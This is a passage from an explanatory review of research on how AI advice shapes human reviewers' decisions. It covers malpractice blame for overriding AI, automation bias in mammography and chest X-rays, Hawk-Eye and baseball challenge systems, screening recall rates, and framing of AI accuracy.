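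Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that hospitals face a trade-off because reading every scan twice takes longer. His co-author Grayson Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists without time for a second reading can protect themselves by agreeing with the AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests.

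The percentages are unlikely to carry over to a courtroom. Mock jurors read a short description and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear from expert witnesses on both sides and discuss the case. Every participant also knew that the patient had come to harm. A radiologist deciding about a scan faces a smaller risk, because the patient may not be ill, the illness may be noticed before it does damage, or the patient may not sue. The comparison between versions is more reliable than any single percentage, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the versions.

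### Rejecting advice about treatment

An AI that recommends treatments may advise doctors to depart from standard care. Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following such advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with US adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses.

Participants read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the woman in every version, and participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

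Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinion often decides a malpractice case. Higher ratings mean less blame:

| Participants | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
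|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | about 6.1 | 5.79 |

The newer results agree with those of Tobia and colleagues on the main point. Every group thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was nonstandard, participants judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable, although the 2020 participants rated accepting it slightly more reasonable. So the law seems less of an obstacle to accepting nonstandard AI advice than the scholars had feared.

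A doctor who rejects standard advice departs from normal practice as well as from the AI, so that comparison exaggerates the penalty for overruling the AI. Comparing doctors who gave the same treatment is fairer. Among US adults in 2023, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had advised against it, a difference of 0.42 points. The difference was also 0.42 for the nonstandard dose. In 2020, both differences were 1.22.

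By this measure, the penalty for overruling the AI fell by about two-thirds in three years. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but the two surveys recruited people through different companies, which could also explain the fall. Among German adults, the penalty was only 0.30 points for the standard dose and 0.07 for the nonstandard one.

The German physicians were more lenient overall than either group of laypeople. But they rated a colleague who gave the nonstandard dose about 0.75 points higher if the AI had recommended it. So a doctor can't assume that medical experts will ignore the AI's advice when they judge an override.

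### Blame for doing too little

All the radiologists in the mock-jury experiments had done too little, so those experiments can't show whether people also blame radiologists for doing too much. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, examined disagreement in both directions. They asked 1,606 US adults to imagine getting the results of a lung cancer scan. The options were another scan in six months if the risk of cancer was low, or more detailed imaging straight away if it was medium.

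Participants rated a radiologist lower for advising less testing than the AI, but not for advising more. When the radiologist recommended waiting and the AI recommended immediate imaging, participants' agreement with the radiologist averaged 4.01 on a six-point scale. It averaged 4.55 when both recommended waiting, 4.57 when a radiologist working without AI recommended waiting, and 4.63 when the radiologist recommended immediate imaging and the AI recommended waiting. Participants were also less willing to recommend the radiologist who advised less testing than the AI, and only 48% chose to follow that advice, compared with 63–65% in the other groups.

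This is the lopsided blame a radiologist would expect if missed cancers cause more trouble than needless tests. In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, a reviewer is penalized only when an override turns out to be wrong, but these participants never learned who was right. Their disapproval is closer to the alternative version of the model, in which every override carries a fixed penalty, except that they disapproved only when the radiologist did less than the AI recommended.

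The pattern depends partly on what patients want. About 40% of participants said they generally prefer more medical intervention, and they were especially critical of the radiologist who recommended waiting against the AI's advice. The 19% who prefer less intervention were more critical than people with neutral preferences when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI did. If more patients preferred less intervention, the radiologist might be criticized for overruling the AI in either direction.

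### When the AI's result stays on file

Jurors can hold an AI's flag against a radiologist only if someone can find out about it. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. The paper also cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

An experiment published in 2023 tested whether such a record changes how radiologists read chest X-rays. Six radiologists read the same 90 X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw results that they believed came from an AI, though the researchers had written them. The researchers deliberately made twelve of the results wrong, clearing four patients who had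 cancer and flagging eight who did not.

In one session the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. In the last session the result stayed on file and a box marked the suspicious area on each flagged X-ray. These were the error rates on the twelve cases, after the researchers left out one radiologist who had doubted the cover story:

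| Session | Misses when the AI wrongly cleared the patient | False alarms when the AI wrongly flagged the patient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results led radiologists to make many more errors, even when the results were not kept on file. Keeping them on file raised false alarms by a further 5.5 percentage points, which was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and misses by a further 6.3 points, which could be chance (p = 0.13). Keeping the results therefore accounts for about a sixth of the total rise in false alarms and at most about a fifth of the rise in misses. Most of the effect must have other causes, such as trust in a tool the radiologists had heard was accurate.

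The experiment was also small. Five radiologists each read eight wrongly flagged X-rays, making 40 decisions per session, so a difference of 5.5 points is about two decisions. But nobody in the experiment could sue, so a real record might have a stronger effect than an imaginary one. Some of the radiologists may simply have felt uncomfortable about leaving a visible disagreement on file.

Misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7% in the session with the box, which is surprising because the box never appeared on the X-rays that the AI had wrongly cleared. The researchers suggest that the box saved radiologists effort on flagged cases and left them more attention for the rest. But that session always came last, after the radiologists had seen every X-ray three times, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

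Radiologists may also worry less once they get used to a tool. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, radiologists in Britain's National Health Service named liability as their main legal and ethical concern before their hospital introduced an AI for chest X-rays. Some were slightly wary of disagreeing with it at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it. This is weak evidence about how they decided, because they were describing their feelings in interviews. American radiologists may also have more reason to fear a lawsuit.

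### When the AI checks the decision afterwards

An AI can also change decisions without advising anyone beforehand. In professional tennis, officials call a ball "in" or "out" without seeing the output of Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call, and the stadium screen then shows whether Hawk-Eye contradicts it. Because the officials have no suggestion to follow or override, any change in their calls has to come from what they have learned from earlier corrections or from the prospect of being corrected in public.

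*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye recorded where the balls landed in both periods, so the researchers could identify the officials' mistakes even when nobody challenged the call.

Once players could challenge calls, officials called more close balls "in". Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside it, mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points, though that fall on its own could be chance (p = 0.26). The researchers found stronger evidence of a shift when they compared the change just outside the line with the average change over the first 40 mm inside it, a difference of 14.5 points (p = 0.034). When they used only tournaments with matches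 from both before and after challenges were allowed, the difference was 10.2 points and no longer statistically significant.

This is probably because the two mistakes have different consequences. If officials call a ball "in" and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the correction usually settles who won the point. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire has to judge whether the player could have returned the ball, and then either award the point or order a replay. The players can dispute that decision, so calling "in" is safer for an official who wants to avoid an argument.

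Officials moved towards calling balls "in", even though, among mistakes within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34% of the mistaken "in" calls and only 22% of the mistaken "out" calls. If they had only wanted to avoid corrections, they should arguably have moved towards "out". Their shift suggests that the trouble a correction causes matters more to them than how often it happens. Within a match, they also reacted more strongly after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call than after it reversed an "in" call. But Almog and colleagues say they can't separate the fear of disputes from embarrassment or learning.

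The shift may have corrected an earlier bias towards "out". Before players could challenge calls, officials made 8.3 mistaken "out" calls and 5.6 mistaken "in" calls for every 100 balls within 100 mm of the line. Afterwards they made 6.3 and 6.2. Overall accuracy didn't get worse, which counts against the worry that officials would take less care because Hawk-Eye could correct them. But for serves within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%.

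A hospital that ran an AI check after each radiologist's report could create a similar incentive if correcting one kind of error caused more trouble than correcting the other. But radiologists might fear corrections less than officials do under Hawk-Eye, because they can reasonably dispute a medical AI's findings. Hawk-Eye's average error is 3.6 mm, so officials have little ground for disputing its calls.

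Major League Baseball introduced a comparable system in 2026. The umpire calls each pitch a ball or a strike, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can ask an automated system for a binding ruling. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million calls since 2015 and 8,447 challenges from 2026, of which 54% succeeded. For each edge of the strike zone, it estimated where umpires switched from "ball" to "strike" (roughly the criterion) and how sharply they switched (roughly d′).

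In 2026 the strike zone umpires called shrank towards the automated one by more than expected from the earlier trend, while the sharpness of their calls stayed on trend. The league also redefined the strike zone that season, so umpires may partly have been adapting to the new definition. Almog and colleagues cite another 2026 study of the same system, by Michopoulos and colleagues, which found that umpires' thresholds can shift within a game when challenges put more pressure on one kind of call than the other.

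Individual corrections had only a brief effect in the baseball data. After a successful challenge turned a "ball" into a strike, umpires called a slightly wider strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game. Having a strike changed to a ball seemed to make them call a narrower one, though this result was less certain. Neither adjustment was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game.

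## Does AI advice make clinical reviewers more cautious?

The mock jurors' reactions give a radiologist a reason to act on an AI's flag. But an AI in a screening programme clears far more scans than it flags, so a radiologist who relies on it may also recall fewer women for further tests. In experiments, AI advice has made doctors more cautious about some patients and less cautious about others, depending largely on what the AI suggested. Radiologists in hospitals have often been less influenced by the AI, and recall rates have stayed about the same or risen modestly.

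### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

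With a correct suggestion, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. With a wrong one, the least experienced got 19.8% right, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap between the two scores combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Radiologists working alone would probably have scored in between.

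Some of the AI's wrong suggestions made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. The least experienced radiologists followed these the most, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. AI that overstates how suspicious a mammogram is could therefore make less experienced radiologists overcautious.

A real AI had a different effect on more senior readers. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI tool while a camera tracked their eyes. The tool marks suspicious areas and gives each a score of up to 100. The researchers chose many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 healthy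 scans.

| Cases the AI got wrong | Median share recalled without AI | Median share recalled with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy scans that the AI marked | 79% | 61% |

Readers missed many more cancers when the AI had missed them too. But they also recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, whereas over-adherence would have led them to recall more. Across these 28 cases, c rose from −0.68 to 0, so the readers became less cautious. Their d′ was negative both times (about −0.25, then −0.56) because the healthy scans in this group looked more suspicious than the cancers. The change in d′ is weak evidence because there were so few cases.

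Low AI scores may help explain why the false flags did so little harm. In one healthy scan, reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI had marked three areas, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall without AI, but only two did so with it. The researchers counted the AI's marks as a false positive, but a reader may well find such low scores reassuring. Practice could also have contributed, since the readers always saw the AI on their second look at a case. But in the chest X-ray experiment that varied whether the AI's results stayed on file, false flags raised false alarms by about 30 percentage points.

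Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers partly to reduced search. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes them as saying that readers searched with less effort and paused less often when the AI failed to highlight the right area. But the rate fell by only about 6%, which seems too little to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found without AI. Some readers may have seen the cancer again and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

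Eye movements didn't change when the AI was right. This is slightly odd, because readers can't tell whether the AI has missed something on an unmarked scan, so any drop in searching should also appear on unmarked scans that are healthy. But the test set had only six of these, so the study could easily have missed the effect.

Taib and colleagues want AI companies to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can often dismiss a false alarm. They add that companies should do this without putting more marks on each scan. Median reading time was 25 seconds for scans with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

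A more accurate AI can still help readers distinguish cases with disease from those without. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, another eye-tracking study, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and had a higher average AUC with AI than without.

### Readers move towards the AI's own setting

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that radiologists recalled far more women than usual when half the women in a test set had cancer. Six weeks later, the same radiologists read the set's 758 mammograms again with an AI that flagged or cleared each exam. The researchers set the AI to clear healthy women about as often as an average radiologist does in ordinary screening, so it flagged far fewer healthy women than these radiologists had recalled.

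| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.75 | +0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.25 | +0.63 |

The radiologists discriminated better and became less cautious when they used the AI. On both measures, they ended up about halfway between their own earlier results and the AI's. An AI set to flag more exams would presumably have made them more cautious.

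Radiologists switched from flagging an exam without AI to clearing it with AI in 168 readings, and from clearing to flagging in only six. Some answers would change in any second reading, but chance should produce changes in both directions. The woman had cancer in 57 of the 168 readings that switched to clearing. Nearly all the changes were in exams that the radiologists had rated 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant definite cancer. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's expectation that a recommendation matters most in hard cases.

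After the radiologists had discussed the flagged exams and decided whom to recall, there were 71 fewer false alarms and 23 more missed cancers with AI than without it. That is an improvement only if a missed cancer is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Most of the additional misses were small invasive tumours. With AI, the radiologists took an average of 13 seconds to double-read an exam instead of 21.

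An AI couldn't have raised radiologists' specificity by 19 points in the original screening, because they had already cleared 98% of the healthy women. If a gain that large were possible in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the trade would look much better. With cancer in one woman in 200, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would spare about 600 women a needless recall for each extra cancer missed.

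### From test sets to the clinic

The AI tools in these experiments were wrong much more often than those in clinical use. Sánchez makes this point about Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, where the AI made 12 errors in 40 cases, and adds that the readings had no consequences. The artificially high error rate could bias the results in either direction. Radiologists who notice several bad suggestions in one sitting may start to ignore the AI, whereas those who have seen it give correct suggestions for months may stop checking it. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna whom Hall quotes, worries about the second possibility. She argues that even experienced radiologists might not notice if a software update made a familiar AI less accurate.

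Taib and colleagues' readers had little experience of working with AI, so their results may not apply to long-term users. Experience in reading scans doesn't fully protect against wrong AI suggestions. It reduced the harm from them in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but readers with a median of 14 years' experience still missed many cancers in Taib and colleagues' study. Less specialised readers may have more to gain from a good AI. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane describes a July 2026 study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists.

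The tests could also understate the harm because a high share of their cases are cancers. Jeremy Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard, says that readers miss more cases of a disease as it becomes rarer (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). He says about 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer, so an AI's failure to flag a cancer could do more harm in screening there than in the tests.

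Any loss of vigilance might also continue after the AI is switched off. Sánchez describes a Polish study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined the work of 19 experienced endoscopists, who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so differences between the patients in each period could also explain the fall.

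### Flags from an AI and flags from a colleague

Swedish radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD trial were reluctant to act on an AI's flags. Two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and any flag sent the case to a discussion between radiologists, who decided whether to recall the woman. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, compared these decisions according to who had raised the flag:

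| Who flagged the mammogram | Cases | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25.0% |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The radiologists sent home 95% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, so an AI flag didn't make recall the default. They also recalled 57% of the women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had cleared. Those 360 recalls found 9 cancers, compared with 61 cancers from 244 recalls when the AI and one radiologist had flagged the scan. The radiologists seem to have given the AI too little weight both when it flagged a scan and when it cleared one, much as those in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did.

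The cancer rates don't prove this, because they are averages, and a decision threshold is the lowest level of suspicion at which radiologists would still recall a woman. If the AI flagged a few obvious cancers and many scans with nothing visibly wrong, radiologists using the same threshold for every flag would recall few of these women and find cancer in many of those they recalled. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers accept that the AI may have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. They planned to check how many of the women sent home later developed cancer, which would be a better test.

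Doctors don't always treat an AI differently from a colleague. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Recall rates in screening programmes

Screening programmes have compared the total number of women radiologists recall with and without AI. The largest comparison is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. According to Lund University, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious findings.

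| Programme | What the AI did | Recall rate | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, first 80,033 women | Assigned one or two readers and marked findings | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without | 6.1 with AI, 5.1 without |
| Spanish study, 2026 | Removed low-risk exams from human reading | 14.8% higher with AI, in relative terms | 7.3 with AI, 6.3 without |
| Johns Hopkins, United States | Gave a risk category and marked findings for a single reader | 12.8% with AI, 12.3% before | 7.0 with AI, 6.7 before |

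Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final MASAI results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sánchez reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This gives a d′ of 3.03 with AI and 2.81 without. c fell from 0.77 to 0.66, but only because it depends on the hit rate as well as the false alarm rate. Healthy women were no more likely to be recalled, so the gain came from better discrimination rather than more caution. However, the gain reflects the whole procedure, including how many radiologists read each scan, so it can't show how an individual radiologist responded to a mark.

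The Spanish programme did recall more women, but France's Institut national du cancer reports that the increase depended on the type of scan. With ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, AI raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points and found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about eight extra recalls for each extra cancer. With tomosynthesis, the layered X-ray, neither the recall rate nor the cancer detection rate changed. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recalled women were about as likely to have cancer as before.

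Radiologists in the Spanish study read only about a third of the exams. Removing the low-risk exams roughly triples the share of women with cancer among the rest, which might make radiologists more willing to recall women, as it seems to have done in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' test set. But that share would still be only about 2%, far below the 50% in the test set. The extra recalls may instead come from the AI drawing attention to more findings.

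At Johns Hopkins, neither the recall rate nor the detection rate changed significantly. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* breaks down the 24,520 exams that radiologists read with AI. The AI put 61.3% of them in its low-risk category, but radiologists still recalled 8.5% of those women and found eight cancers, or about one for every 160 recalls, compared with one for every 3.7 recalls in the highest-risk category. The radiologists were willing to recall women the AI rated low-risk, though they may have recalled even more of them before they had the AI.

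Including those eight, radiologists found 15 cancers that the AI hadn't marked. Even with an unchanged detection rate, they could have missed more of these unmarked cancers than they would have without AI, as Taib and colleagues observed. In that experiment, readers found 39% of unmarked cancers with AI and 71% without it. At those rates, the 15 cancers would come from a total of about 38, of which radiologists would have found about 27 without AI. They would therefore have missed 12 more unmarked cancers with AI, or 0.5 per 1,000 women, while its correct marks helped them find about as many others. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from ten readers and a set of unusually difficult cases.

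### Five years of AI for blood clots in the lungs

A pulmonary embolism is a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Missing one can be fatal, so diagnosing it is usually the cautious choice, although the blood thinners that treat it can cause bleeding. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system as its sites introduced an AI to detect these clots, starting in 2019. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows a bright orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. Other scans keep their place and get a grey marker.

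Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's all-clears and 84% of its flags, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept all-clears more readily. But even a perfect radiologist would agree with a larger share of all-clears than flags, because most patients have no clot. Suppose 10% of patients have one, and the AI has the average accuracy the paper cites for such tools, a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. Its all-clears would be right 98% of the time and its flags 41% of the time, so a radiologist who agreed with 84% of the flags would be following the AI far too often. The hospital's AI may have been more accurate than that, so the agreement rates alone can't show whether radiologists trusted it too much or too little.

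The change over time is more informative. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. They rejected 2–3% of its all-clears throughout. If the patients and the AI's accuracy stayed much the same, the radiologists were diagnosing more clots on flagged scans without becoming less willing to diagnose them on cleared ones. Of all the hospital evidence, this looks most like AI making reviewers more cautious. The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right or simply stopped questioning them, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which.

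Patients' death rates hardly changed after the AI was introduced. Follow-up scans are also inconclusive, partly because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

Radiologists also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Even after five years, some rejected half of the AI's flags and others accepted nearly all of them, with no clear link to experience. Radiologists who moved their cursor over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of flags, while those who did so for far fewer or far more alerts agreed with 81%. Agreement with the AI was therefore not simply a result of radiologists failing to look at the alerts.

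### CT scans for a suspected collapsed lung

A pneumothorax is air trapped around a lung, which can make the lung collapse. A CT scan can confirm it, so ordering one is the cautious choice for a doctor who is unsure, but the scan exposes the patient to radiation and takes time and money. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye 20 chest X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax. The physicians first judged each X-ray without AI, then saw an AI's marks on it and decided whether to order a CT.

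After physicians saw the AI's marks, the share of responses that called for a CT rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. It rose by 31.6 percentage points for patients with a pneumothorax and by 5.7 points for those without. Part of this increase probably comes from how the questions were worded. Before seeing the marks, physicians could request a CT only by answering that they weren't sure, so those who answered "yes, there is a pneumothorax" couldn't request one. Afterwards, they were all asked directly whether they wanted a CT. This difference may also explain why requests rose for patients without a pneumothorax, on whose X-rays the AI had marked nothing. About 30% of the paired answers contradicted each other.

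The result is clearer for the five X-rays with a subtle pneumothorax. Physicians answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times, although they could have said they were unsure and wanted a CT. After seeing the AI's flag, they ordered a CT in 211 of those cases, or 62%. The flag made these physicians more cautious, but they may have looked again and seen the problem, or ordered the CT to be safe. Every AI result in the study was correct, so the experiment can't show how many needless scans a false flag would cause. Sánchez calls the idea that AI leads doctors to order more defensive tests plausible but untested.

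### Treatment decisions

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors notice that an AI's advice is wrong when they can see their patients' outcomes. In two experiments, a total of 223 physicians each saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

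The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. After the last patient, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
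| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the "low sensitivity" label made physicians less cautious, since they withheld an effective drug from 44% of the patients who had the condition. In the second, the "high sensitivity" label led them to give most patients a drug that didn't work. In both experiments, the physicians later rated the drug as if the label had been right.

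The physicians' own decisions made the first mistake harder to spot. Because they treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A physician who kept track only of recoveries would have thought the AI was right. Few physicians left enough "high sensitivity" patients untreated to find out how they would do without the drug. Awanzo and Thompson's example of treatment limits for very premature babies has the same problem.

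This can't explain the second experiment, in which both groups recovered equally often. There, physicians may have wrongly concluded that the drug worked because many patients took it and then got better. Their ratings of the drug rose with the number of patients they had treated.

The physicians had some reason to follow the labels at first, since they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the recoveries should at least have affected the final ratings. Every group saw labels, so the experiments can't show how much the AI raised or lowered treatment rates. Physicians who thought the AI more reliable didn't follow the labels more closely, so trust in this particular AI is less likely to explain why physicians followed them.

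AI advice can also correct doctors who aren't cautious enough. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. The right response was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but only 12% of the physicians chose it at first. Another 62% preferred an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. Nobody chose the most aggressive option, an urgent procedure to examine the heart's arteries.

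The physicians then read advice from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and could change their answers. Average accuracy on four questions about the case rose from 47% to 65% among those shown a white man as the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those shown a Black woman. Many of the gains came on the question about where to send the patient. The wrong answers to that question were all less cautious than the right one, so physicians who corrected their answers became more cautious.

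The trial randomised only which patient the physicians saw. Everyone got the AI's advice, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case a second time. GPT-4 also had a written description of a subtle abnormality on the heart tracing, while physicians had to spot the abnormality themselves. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the patient's score on a standard measure of heart risk would have stayed in the same category without the abnormality.

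The caution came from the particular advice GPT-4 gave. When Goh and colleagues gave the same case to the May 2024 version of ChatGPT, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. Physicians who followed that advice would have made the same mistake most of them had made on their own.

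## Does gain or loss wording change how far people rely on an AI?

How far people follow an AI may depend on the wording around its advice as well as the advice itself. Designers can choose gain or loss wording in three places. They can describe the AI's accuracy as "80% correct" or "20% wrong", present the task as a chance to earn a reward for good decisions or a risk of losing money for bad ones, and word the AI's prediction for a patient as a chance of living or a chance of dying.

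Wording about an AI's accuracy could change how much a reviewer trusts all of its suggestions. Wording about the task could change how hard the reviewer works, and the wording of a prediction could change how serious one case looks. Researchers have studied these three effects much less than the classic framing problems.

### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested accuracy wording on 175 university students. The students imagined they were clinicians looking for an invented disease in images of tissue. Each image mixed dark and light cells, and the more common colour showed whether the patient had the disease. For the first 60 images, a supposed AI labelled each one "positive" or "negative". The label was right for 50 images and wrong for all ten images with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The students then classified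 25 more images without AI.

Before they started, 64 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 17%, which the researchers rounded to 20%. On the ten images that the AI got wrong, students who had read "20% wrong" made errors 13% of the time. The rate was 20% for those who had read "80% correct" and 29% for those who had read nothing about accuracy.

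The experiment doesn't show that "20% wrong" protects people better than "80% correct", although these averages look like a framing effect and Vicente and Matute discuss them as one. The only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no information, and it appeared only in the second five of the ten images (p = 0.022). When they compared the two wordings directly on those five images, they found no sign of a difference (p = 0.997).

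It doesn't show that the wordings are equivalent either. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 percentage points in favour of "80% correct" to 18 points in favour of "20% wrong". An effect as strong as the one Peng and colleagues found for ratings of a drug would be about 20 points here, which is unlikely, but a smaller effect is quite possible.

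It is uncertain whether giving any information helped at all. Mostly dark cells meant disease for half the students, and mostly light cells did for the other half. In an analysis of all ten images that accounted for this difference, the three groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.068).

The students' estimates of the AI's accuracy are also puzzling. Those who had read nothing about its accuracy made the closest guess, that it was wrong 22% of the time, yet they had copied its mistakes most often. Those who had read "80% correct" guessed 35%, and those who had read "20% wrong" guessed 27%. If the wording worked by changing how accurate people thought the AI was, the "80% correct" group should have made the fewest errors. But the students guessed after the task and may have thought differently during it.

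An overall error rate also did not show that this AI made all its mistakes on one type of image. Students who knew this could have ignored the AI on those images and trusted it on the rest.

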